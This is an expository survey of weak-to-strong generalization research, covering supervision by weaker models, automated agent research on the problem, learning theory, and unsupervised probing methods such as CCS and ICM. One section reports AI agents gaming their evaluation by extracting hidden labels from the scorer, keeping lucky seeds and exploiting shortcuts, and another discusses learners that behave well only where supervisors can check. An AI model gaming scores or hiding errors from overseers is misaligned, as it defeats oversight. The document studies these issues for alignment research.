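A large model may be able to imitate human supervisors more easily than small language models. The GPT-4 models learned from human text, and representing what people say and believe, including their common mistakes, helps predict that text much more than representing the particular mistakes of a small language model. If people supplied the weak labels, "what a person would say" might be an easier rule to learn than the truth.

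To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations for science questions. The supervisor's probe used only some of the features available to the learner's probe, so the learner could reproduce every error exactly, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. When they replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the learner became much more accurate than its labels. In the experiment where they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, average PGR was only about 0.05 even with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

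The second difference is that internet pretraining data already contains examples of people answering science questions and arguing about whether excuses are valid. A few thousand weak labels may only need to indicate which of these familiar tasks to perform. This makes it easier for a learner to recover human moral judgement from a GPT-2-level supervisor, but it would help less with judgements better than any in the text.

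Leaked answers cannot explain all the results, because the learners in Burns and colleagues' image experiment had pretrained on images without any labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that some kind of pretraining is necessary, because a learner without it gets stuck in the noise of high-dimensional data. It supports this with evidence from artificial data and hundreds of language model checkpoints. So unlabeled data does help here, and the question for values is whether the model has learned anything from it beyond what people already say.

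Burns and colleagues assume that developers can make a model safe enough to do alignment research without first settling how to combine people's values, and they do not aim to recover human values as a whole. They also assume that the model has some natural concept, "such as honesty", that extends in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. Their experiments do not test this second assumption, because they score the learner only on cases that already have trusted labels.

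### Nine agents searching for a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve these results. The supervisor was a version of the language model Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, and the learner was a version with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict preferences between chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents' 800 combined hours of work cost about $18,000.

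The agents did not have the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to suit this dataset.

They do not say which method reached 0.97, but they describe five others:

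| Method | PGR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Find a direction in the learner's activations without labels, then reward confident and consistent answers | 0.93 | The preference is a prominent, consistent distinction in the learner |
| Estimate where the supervisor errs and correct its labels | 0.78 | The untrained learner already has informative preferences |
| Keep examples whose labels fit their neighbours in the learner's representation | 0.75 | Similar examples share a true label |
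| Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first | 0.68 | Confident labels are more often correct |
| Trust examples on which the learner's loss falls most during training | 0.62 | Correct labels are easier to learn |

The best of these uses a technique from unsupervised elicitation, which tries to extract a model's knowledge without labels. The weak labels then determine which end of the direction it finds means "better". In a later stage, the method shows the learner each pair of responses in both orders. If the learner gives the first response a 70% chance of being better, it should give that response the same 70% when it comes second. This check is a compatibility function in Balcan and Blum's sense because it scores a rule without labels. It eliminates rules that favour whichever response comes first. But a rule that always picks the longer response gets a perfect score, so the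 check cannot distinguish human preferences from other consistent rankings.

The agents' "overlap density" method, which computes something different from Shin and colleagues' measure, selects examples by their neighbours and relies on the cluster assumption. It would therefore remove many random errors, but if invoices form a group in the learner's representation, it would keep the clerk's wrong labels on them. The last method in the table has the same problem, since a learner can pick up a simple systematic error as quickly as the truth.

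### Where the improvement carried over

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on judging solutions to maths and coding problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the better method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the learner worse on coding. This second method relied on the learner's answers from before training, which were much weaker for code.

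The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system and its data on which responses people found helpful. The gain was half a percentage point, which could be due to chance.

A small calculation shows why the method can fail. Suppose that before training, the learner gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. The method estimates that on pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses B 40% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

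$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the corrected label favours A. If the learner had started at 50%, the result would be 0.4 and the label would still favour B. With Claude Sonnet 4, the base model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out those preferences well enough, since they asked only for a single-letter answer.

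The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In maths, one relied on the most common answer to each question, which was usually correct. In coding, agents ran the programs against their own tests, or worked out which language model had written each solution and which models were usually right. Some extracted true labels from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next generation. Anthropic disqualified entries where it detected this kind of gaming. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

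The chat results show that a 4-billion-parameter model can come very close to predicting these preferences with labels from a much smaller model. But the agents found their methods by scoring hundreds of hours of attempts against true labels. If people cannot judge a value reliably, the agents would have no such scores to guide their search. A method chosen on easier cases would have to work unchecked on harder ones, and the results for coding and Claude Sonnet 4 show that performance can change a lot even between tasks with trusted labels.

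### Errors where the supervisor cannot judge

A learner could behave well on everything its supervisor understands and badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. In one of their examples, the supervisor knows about one dangerous drug but not about amphetamine, which the learner knows about. The supervisor's labels can teach the learner to refuse requests about the first drug, but they don't cover amphetamine, so a learner that refuses both kinds of request and one that refuses only the first fit the labels equally well.

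Ideally, the learner extends the rule to the second drug because it represents the two as similar. Yang and colleagues found that this can fail in models trained on preferences and proposed bootstrapping through intermediate models as a partial remedy. "Deception" here refers to a pattern of results and need not involve intent to deceive.

Chess puzzles offer a cleaner test of whether good performance on easy cases extends to hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, often even on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Because the training answers were all correct, this failure came entirely from the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard puzzles.

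Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for errors of this kind in harmlessness. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses for one with 8 billion. The pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two datasets of human preferences for safer responses. For each pair, they compared the average probability a model gave the words of each response. They converted the difference into a confidence between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for the response people chose.

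An error counted as a blind spot if the learner was confidently wrong (confidence below 0.25) where the supervisor was unsure (confidence between 0.25 and 0.75). On PKU-SafeRLHF, blind spots made up 45.7% of the learner's errors when both models had trained by reinforcement learning, but at most 1.9% under three other combinations of training methods. On HH-RLHF, the highest share was 16.2%, for a supervisor trained to imitate preferred responses and a learner trained by reinforcement learning. When both models used reinforcement learning, the share was 7.3%, and both were confidently wrong in another 22.7% of the errors.

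These results support a distinction between inherited errors and new ones, but they are weak evidence about learners that surpass their supervisors. Osooli and colleagues' counts imply that the learners chose the wrong response in 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, so their accuracy was close to chance. The reported figures for the most striking case are also hard to reconcile. They put the learner's average confidence at 0.502, with a standard deviation of 0.117, but also put its confidence below 0.2 on at least 847 pairs. In any single run, that many low values would require a standard deviation of at least 0.136.

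Osooli and colleagues suggest using the variance of the learner's confidence as a warning sign because it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of blind-spot errors across the eight settings. Some correlation is expected, since a learner whose confidence stays near 0.5 cannot be confidently wrong. They did not test whether reducing the variance would prevent the errors.

### Fairness, robustness and harmlessness

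A learner can become more accurate than its supervisor without becoming fairer or safer. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) measured fairness, privacy, resistance to inputs designed to mislead the model, and robustness to inputs unlike the training data. With ordinary training on weak labels, learners surpassed their supervisors on some measures of robustness but showed no such pattern for fairness.

The researchers then added a penalty during the supervisor's training to make it more trustworthy. The supervisor improved, but the learner surpassed it consistently only in robustness to unfamiliar data. When the learner's training included the penalty too, it surpassed its supervisor in everything except privacy. Because the penalty trained the learner directly to be fair, the gain in fairness shows that weak labels can work together with a separate measure of fairness that someone has already chosen.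 It does not show that a learner can infer a fairer rule from flawed labels.

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to be harmless using scores from automated evaluators. They first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. Then, in repeated rounds, they generated prompts that exposed each model's current weaknesses, had the evaluators score its responses for safety and helpfulness, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, safety was 41.2% better than in the models without safety training and 17.1% better than in models trained on a much larger set of human preferences.

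This shows that people need not label every example. But the evaluators supervising the learners were the larger models, with 8 and 13 billion parameters compared with the learners' 1 to 2 billion. The learners may also have kept some of their original safety training, which would make harmlessness easier to restore than to learn for the first time. Another automated evaluator measured the final safety scores, so a type of harm that all the evaluators overlook would not show up in the results.

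### Choosing which weak labels to use

If some weak labels do more harm than good, the learner could train on only the reliable ones. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the supervisor's labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The learner could be more selective by also using its own knowledge to judge which labels are reliable.

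Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to predict whether the learner knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the learner trains on its own answer. Otherwise it uses the weak label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 supervising a version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters, the PGRs on three question-answering datasets were as follows:

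| Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

On BoolQ, the learner trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its supervisor, at 62.2% compared with 64.9%. Reinforcing the learner's own predictions on every example reduced its accuracy on balance there, while reinforcing them selectively helped.

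The classifier accounted for most of the improvement. With a stronger supervisor, the PGR on CosmosQA was 0.45 for the full method, 0.38 without the adjustment towards similar questions and 0.21 without the classifier. The adjustment is small because it gives the original weak label a weight of 0.9. If that label is 0.4 and the labels of similar questions average 0.9, the result is 0.45, which still rounds to "no".

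To train the classifier, Lang, Huang and Li needed correct answers to science questions from another dataset, ARC. They then measured how well it separated questions the learner could answer from those it could not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier generalized to SciQ, which also contains science questions, with a score of 0.89, but not to a set of maths problems, where it scored 0.48.

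*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of true labels to train a filter on the supervisor's activations. The filter predicts which weak labels are correct, and the learner trains only on labels that pass. The process can repeat, with each learner supervising a larger one.

Neither approach removes the need for trusted judgements. If people label moral questions to train the classifier or filter, "the learner knows the answer" will mean that the learner agrees with those people. Where they share a mistaken belief, the classifier would learn to accept answers that repeat it. Selective training could still help if the people were reliable on the questions they labelled and the classifier remained accurate on questions they could not answer. The maths result shows that the second condition can fail even when every question has an undisputed answer.

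## A fixed representation that filters out the supervisor's errors

Selective training needs a classifier or filter to decide which weak labels to trust. A learner can also avoid some of its supervisor's errors without selecting labels, because its representation cannot express those errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) works out how much this improves accuracy. The learner is a pretrained model with a fixed representation. Training only fits a simple rule, usually linear, on top of that representation, and the rule predicts a number, such as a score for an answer.

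### An error the learner has no features for

Suppose a rater scores an assistant's answers. Each answer is accurate or not (*a*), has a confident tone or not (*c*), and reaches the rater in the morning or the afternoon (*m*). These three variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The correct score is 2*a*. The rater gives 2*a* + *c* + 2*m*, because confidence impresses them and they are more generous in the morning.

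The rater's average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The learner's representation contains accuracy and tone but not the time of day, since the text of an answer does not show when someone read it. The learner's best fit to the rater's scores is therefore 2*a* + *c*, which removes the larger error, from time of day, but keeps the smaller one, from tone, leaving an average squared error of 1.

The learner's scores differ from the rater's by 2*m*, so their average squared disagreement, called the misfit, is 4. This equals the improvement from 5 to 1. Anyone who has both sets of scores can calculate the misfit without knowing any of the correct scores.

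### Why the gain equals the misfit

Let *f* be the true scores, *w* the supervisor's and *s* the learner's, and write ‖·‖² for an average square over all inputs. Expanding the supervisor's error gives

$$\|w-f\|^2 = \|s-f\|^2 + \|w-s\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-f)]$$

The first term on the right is the learner's error and the second is the misfit. The learner improves by at least the misfit if the last term is not negative. Charikar and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the true rule lies in the learner's hypothesis class and that the class is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two rules in the class is also in it. Linear rules on fixed features form a convex class.

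Now start at *s* and move a small fraction *t* of the way towards *f*. The new rule is a weighted average of *s* and *f*, so it is still in the class. Since *s* is the rule in the class closest to *w*, the move cannot bring it any closer. For small *t*, the squared distance to *w* changes by about 2*t* 𝔼[(*w* − *s*)(*s* − *f*)], so this quantity cannot be negative. Therefore

$$\|s-f\|^2 \le \|w-f\|^2 - \|w-s\|^2$$

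This is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Training projects the supervisor's scores onto the learner's class, much as a perpendicular line takes a point to the nearest spot on a floor. When the class consists of all linear rules on a set of features, the last term in the expansion is zero, so the gain equals the misfit exactly.

Disagreement with the weak labels lowers the limit on the learner's error here, whereas it raised the limit in the film-review theorems. The true rule lies in the class, so anything in the weak labels that the learner cannot express must be error. If the class only comes within a squared distance ε of the truth, Charikar and colleagues add a term of order √ε to the limit. With ε at 0.01, that could add about 0.1, ignoring constants. Having a finite number of weak labels, *n*, adds another term of order *n*<sup>−1/4</sup>, and halving that term takes 16 times as many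 labels.

In their experiments with artificial data, the gain was close to the misfit. They also used small chemistry language models to supervise a larger one in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. On one dataset, they ranked eight learners by the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which should be an upper limit on the learner's error. The learner with the lowest limit was the most accurate, but all eight had true errors between 0.04 and 0.17 above their limits, so their gains fell short of the misfit. This may be because the true rule lay partly outside the learners' class.

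Another of their experiments shows how much depends on this assumption. When they cut the pretraining data sharply, the larger network ended up with a worse representation than the smaller one. The larger network still disagreed with its supervisor, but now the misfit roughly matched the accuracy it lost. Misfit measures how much of the supervisor's labeling the learner fails to reproduce, whether or not that part was wrong.

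Charikar and colleagues' theorem covers squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to classification, where the learner outputs a probability. They measure misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when the two probabilities are swapped. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the learner gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.64 in the order that standard cross-entropy training minimises and 1.61 in the reverse order. Their guarantee requires minimising the reverse order, so it does not apply to standard training. It also assumes a convex class of rules, and the usual class of logistic rules is not convex, because the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. They therefore train a weighted average of many logistic rules, and in their experiments about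 100 were enough for the gain to track the misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related bound without assuming convexity.

### Errors the learner could copy but does not

A linear learner that fits unlimited weak labels as closely as it can will reproduce every label error it can express. If it fits them less closely, it may avoid some of those errors too.

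Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study supervisors that have overfit the noise in their training labels. Ridge regression reduces this overfitting by penalizing large weights, which shrinks them towards zero. Suppose a supervisor fits 500 features to 2,000 labels, each the sum of a true score and random noise, where the scores and the noise both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the supervisor's squared error against the true scores is about 0.33. A learner with unlimited labels from this supervisor and a penalty of 1/3 multiplies all the supervisor's weights by 0.75. Shrinking the signal adds an error of 0.25², or about 0.06, but the error from noise falls to 0.75² × 0.33, or about 0.19, so the learner's total error is about 0.25, compared with the supervisor's 0.33.

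Moniri and Hassani prove that a learner using a ridge penalty can do better than its supervisor only if the supervisor's own penalty was smaller than ideal. The ideal penalty is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of labels, or 0.25 in this example. If the supervisor's penalty was smaller than that, a learner with more weak labels than features can always improve on the supervisor by choosing a small enough penalty. A learner with fewer weak labels than features must keep its penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

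Their second mechanism can improve even on a supervisor with the ideal penalty. The learner is penalized less along one direction, which represents something it learned in pretraining. For a given penalty, the benefit is proportional to the square of the correlation between that direction and the true one, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 81% of the benefit of a perfect match.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the learner's error can also fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's as the amount of data, *n*, grows. For example, if the supervisor's error fell as *n*<sup>−1/4</sup> and the learner's as *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, then at *n* = 10,000 they would be 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. In some cases, the learner achieves the best possible rate even though the supervisor's error does not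 fall at all. But if the supervisor's size and penalty are already optimal, the learner cannot improve the rate.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) follows a set-up that Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2025. The supervisor and the learner are both networks whose first layer is random and never changes, so they too are linear rules on fixed features. The supervisor has a limited number of features, while the learner has infinitely many. The supervisor trains perfectly on the true function, so its only errors come from having too few features to express that function.

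A projection argument bounds the learner's gain. Suppose the true function has an average square of 1 and the supervisor's error is 0.1. Because the supervisor is the projection of the true function onto the supervisor's features, it equals 0.9 times the true function plus an unrelated pattern with an average square of 0.09, and its error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.1. The learner can filter out the unrelated pattern, but training on these labels does not restore the missing tenth of the true function. The learner's error can therefore fall to 0.1², or 0.01, but no further. Oliveira and Paquette derive the general result that the learner's error is at least the square of the supervisor's.

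The learner must stop training at the right time to get near this limit. After time *t*, it has learned a fraction 1 − *e*<sup>−ψ*t*</sup> of a pattern that it learns at speed ψ. Suppose it learns the true function at speed 1 and the unrelated pattern at speed 0.01. At *t* = 5, it has learned 99% of the supervisor's version of the true function but only 5% of the unrelated pattern, and its error is about 0.011. By *t* = 500, it has learned nearly all of both, and its error is back to about 0.1.

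Oliveira and Paquette show that the learner can reach the quadratic limit when the true function has a single level of complexity. Their result relies on approximate error formulas that closely match their simulations. When the function mixes simple and complex parts, there may be no single stopping time that suits both, because the learner may pick up the supervisor's errors before it has learned the complex part.

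A shortage of weak labels can also keep the learner from copying its supervisor, which explains why Zeinalpour and Najafi found that an intermediate number works best. With 1,000 features and 1,000 weak labels, the labels determine every weight and the learner reproduces its supervisor exactly. With 500 labels, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's rule that lies in a random 500-dimensional subspace. If all features vary equally, the learner loses signal and error in the same proportion and gains nothing. If some features vary more than others, the more variable ones tend to keep more of their weight. They also contribute most to the true scores, so the learner can lose more error than signal.

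In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) prove that a learner can succeed even when its supervisor is barely better than chance. For example, a supervisor whose labels depend equally on one relevant feature and 10,000 irrelevant ones, all independent and normally distributed, is right 50.3% of the time. In Wu and Sahai's model, the learner can express its supervisor's rule exactly, but its representation gives more prominence to the relevant feature. The learner uses the smallest weights that fit its labels, which favours prominent features. As the problem grows, the learner's error goes to zero if it has enough weak labels, but it does no better than chance if it has too few. In some cases, the same learner would fail if it trained on the supervisor's smaller set of correct labels.

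The errors that disappear in these results are mostly noise, spread over features that the learner weights lightly or learns slowly. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of filtering for noise that arises while the supervisor is training. This filtering does not remove a mistake in a prominent direction. If the speeds in the early-stopping example were reversed, at *t* = 5 the learner would have learned nearly all of the mistaken pattern and only 5% of the true one.

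### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining largely determines which directions are prominent in a language model, and Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism depends on this. Their example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both reasoning and vocabulary. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, while vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the language. The supervisor has learned only the vocabulary. A learner that acquired reasoning in pretraining can pick up the vocabulary from the supervisor's labels and combine it with that reasoning.

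Training adjusts the learner's features in this case, so the representation is not fixed. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one training step, the learner's features reflect both the easy and the hard part of the task, whereas the supervisor's reflect only the easy part. They don't prove that the learner's final error is lower, and they warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the learner forget the hard part.

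*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* argues that language models need pretraining to surpass their supervisors, but accepts that learners in some other settings can do so without it. Its theory concerns a target direction that is hard to find from scratch. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the target. When the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, training from that start makes almost no progress, even with correct labels.

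The theory treats pretraining as a search for the direction along which unlabeled inputs vary most. This gives the learner a useful start if the variation is strong enough to detect and the direction is close to the target. Training on weak labels then moves the learner closer to the target until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress. For three example networks, the proof covers starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target. In simulations, learners succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

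The researchers also tested language models saved at different stages of pretraining: 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They kept each model fixed and trained a linear rule on its activations, using labels from a smaller model, to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Learners based on roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to surpass their supervisor, but later ones did, and the improvement eventually levelled off.

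On the harmlessness data, the accuracy of a linear probe on each version of Pythia accounted for about 90% of the variation in the learner's accuracy (*R*² ≈ 0.90). The two should be strongly related, because both the probe and the learner are linear rules on the same activations and differ mainly in their training labels. Still, the experiment shows that a fixed representation can filter out some errors in labels about harmlessness, at least as the dataset defines it.

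### Why unlabeled data cannot certify a gain

The projection argument guarantees a gain only if the true rule lies in the learner's class. It did not in Li and Cai's example with three coins, where the supervisor labels each toss 2*u* + *z* + *v* and the learner has to drop *v*. For any learner that projects the labels onto a linear class in this way, let *q* be the part it leaves out. The reduction in squared error is

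$$\text{gain} = \|q\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,q]$$

The first term is the misfit, which we can measure from unlabeled data alone. The second depends on how the true values *f* relate to the part the learner left out, which we can't learn from unlabeled data. If *f* lies in the learner's class, the second term is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in Charikar and colleagues' theorem.

In the coin example, *q* is *v* and the misfit is 1. If the true value is ½*u* + *v*, then 𝔼[*fq*] = 1 and the gain is −1, so the squared error rises by 1. If the true value is −½*u* − *v*, then 𝔼[*fq*] = −1 and the error falls by 3. Both cases produce the same unlabeled data and weak labels, so any method that uses only these to predict whether training helps must be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases.

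Adding a second supervisor does not solve the problem. Li and Cai add one that labels each toss −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The best mixture gives the first supervisor 5/8 of the weight in one world and 3/8 in the other, and again nothing observable distinguishes the two worlds. Comparing supervisors can show how their errors differ, but it cannot reveal an error they all share.

### How many correct labels it takes

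Correct labels, which Li and Cai call anchors, can show whether training helps because they make it possible to estimate 𝔼[*fq*]. In the coin example, someone could multiply each correct label by *v* and take the average. Training helps if the true average is below ½. If they know in advance only that the correct labels lie between −1.5 and 1.5, then by Hoeffding's inequality, 6 correct labels are enough to identify the gain of 3 with 95% confidence, and 54 are enough to identify the loss of 1. The loss takes more labels because its average, 1, is closer to ½.

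More generally, the number of correct labels needed grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. Li and Cai also consider many questions at once, such as whether the learner gains from each of several mixtures of supervisors. In the worst case, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. In their simulations, when the questions were duplicates, about 100 labels gave a 90% chance of getting every answer right, whether there were 2 questions or 256. When the questions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

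Finding the best mixture also takes relatively few correct labels, because the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and not on the size of the learner's representation. With five supervisors, at most four numbers have to be estimated. If the average square of the correct labels is at most 1 for every input, 100 correct labels keep the expected extra error from choosing the wrong mixture to at most 0.04.

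But random samples can miss rare cases. If one kind of request makes up 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. Li and Cai note that more unlabeled data cannot make up for this.

### A human bias that the model represents clearly

These theorems suggest that if human raters share a bias and a model represents it clearly, a learner using that representation will inherit the bias. This is an inference, since none of the papers tests it on human values. In the rater example, the learner copied the preference for a confident tone because its features included tone. A language model probably represents tone well, because tone helps it predict text.

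Regularisation, early stopping and a shortage of weak labels may not help much here. They work best on errors in minor or slowly learned directions, and tone could easily be a prominent direction. In Burns and colleagues' experiment with linear probes, a learner whose features included all of the supervisor's features hardly improved, which fits this prediction.

A richer representation is more likely to contain the true value, as the projection argument requires, but it is also more likely to contain the supervisor's mistakes. If the learner in the rater example also had the time of each rating, it would reproduce the rater's scores exactly and its error would rise from 1 to 5. A model that represents what its human supervisors would say could reproduce all their mistakes.

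Correct labels can reveal an inherited bias. In the example, the learner scores confident answers one point too high and the others one point too low, so comparing its average error on the two groups would expose the bias. But someone would first have to suspect that tone mattered and find people who can score answers without being influenced by it. If everyone who supplies the "correct" labels shares the bias, the comparison won't reveal it.

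## Searching for truth by consistency: which concept does the learner find?

If everyone who labels an assistant's answers shares a bias, more labels from the same people will not remove it. Some researchers have therefore tried to find truth without labels, by searching a language model's activations for something with the logical consistency of truth, which, for instance, never applies to both a statement and its negation. But other concepts are consistent too. Most people's beliefs about mushrooms, for example, are nearly as consistent as the facts about them. When several concepts meet the condition, a learner tends to find the most salient one, which may not be truth.

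### A loss without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, as in "Is this mushroom edible? Yes" and "Is this mushroom edible? No", then records the model's activations for both versions. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. It then trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true, *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup>, by minimising the average of

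$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. This loss is a compatibility score, but it doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". For their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

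Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with the answers adjusted so that half came out each way, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. Even so, CCS may have found information in the model about which answers were true, rather than about what the model would write.

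A cruder method that ignores consistency did almost as well. It takes the difference between the activations for the two versions of each question and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, so the consistency condition added about one point. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is a salient feature of language models. The result also suggests that the method would find a different feature in a dataset where that feature varied more than truth.

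### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the question has the property, the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0. If not, it gives the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. For 1,000 questions there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets of answers, and every one of them can have zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected loss, that for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the first.

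These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They then trained 50 CCS probes, differing only in their random starting weights, on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS classified the reviews well without the added words, but with them its accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. A substantial number of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. The cruder method also found the random words.

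Unlike the inserted bananas, opinions appear in many real datasets. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random into reviews, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, a few worked examples showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was right except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while classifying other texts well. Like the clerk's mistake about invoices, Alice's is a simple error confined to one kind of input, and these probes learned it without any labels.

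One could try to remove distracting features before searching. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) group the contrast pairs into clusters and subtract the averages within each cluster, which removes distinctions like banana versus shed. But they point out that the next most salient feature may not be knowledge either.

### Labels that predict one another

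Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger condition. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from each other. Its score is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where *P* is the probability the pretrained model gives to label *y<sub>i</sub>* when the other examples and their labels are in its prompt, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

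They illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. One set favours honesty and hacking, and another favours lying and correct code. In these two, knowing one label is little help in predicting the others. The other two sets favour either honesty and correct code or lying and hacking. Their labels are equally easy to predict from one another, so the choice between them depends on the model's understanding of "harmless".

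Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts by giving random labels to about eight examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and resolves any contradictions by trying the consistent alternatives. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 1% chance after 2,500 steps.

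They then trained Llama models on the resulting labels:

| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K (judging solutions to maths problems) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca (choosing the more helpful and harmless response) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

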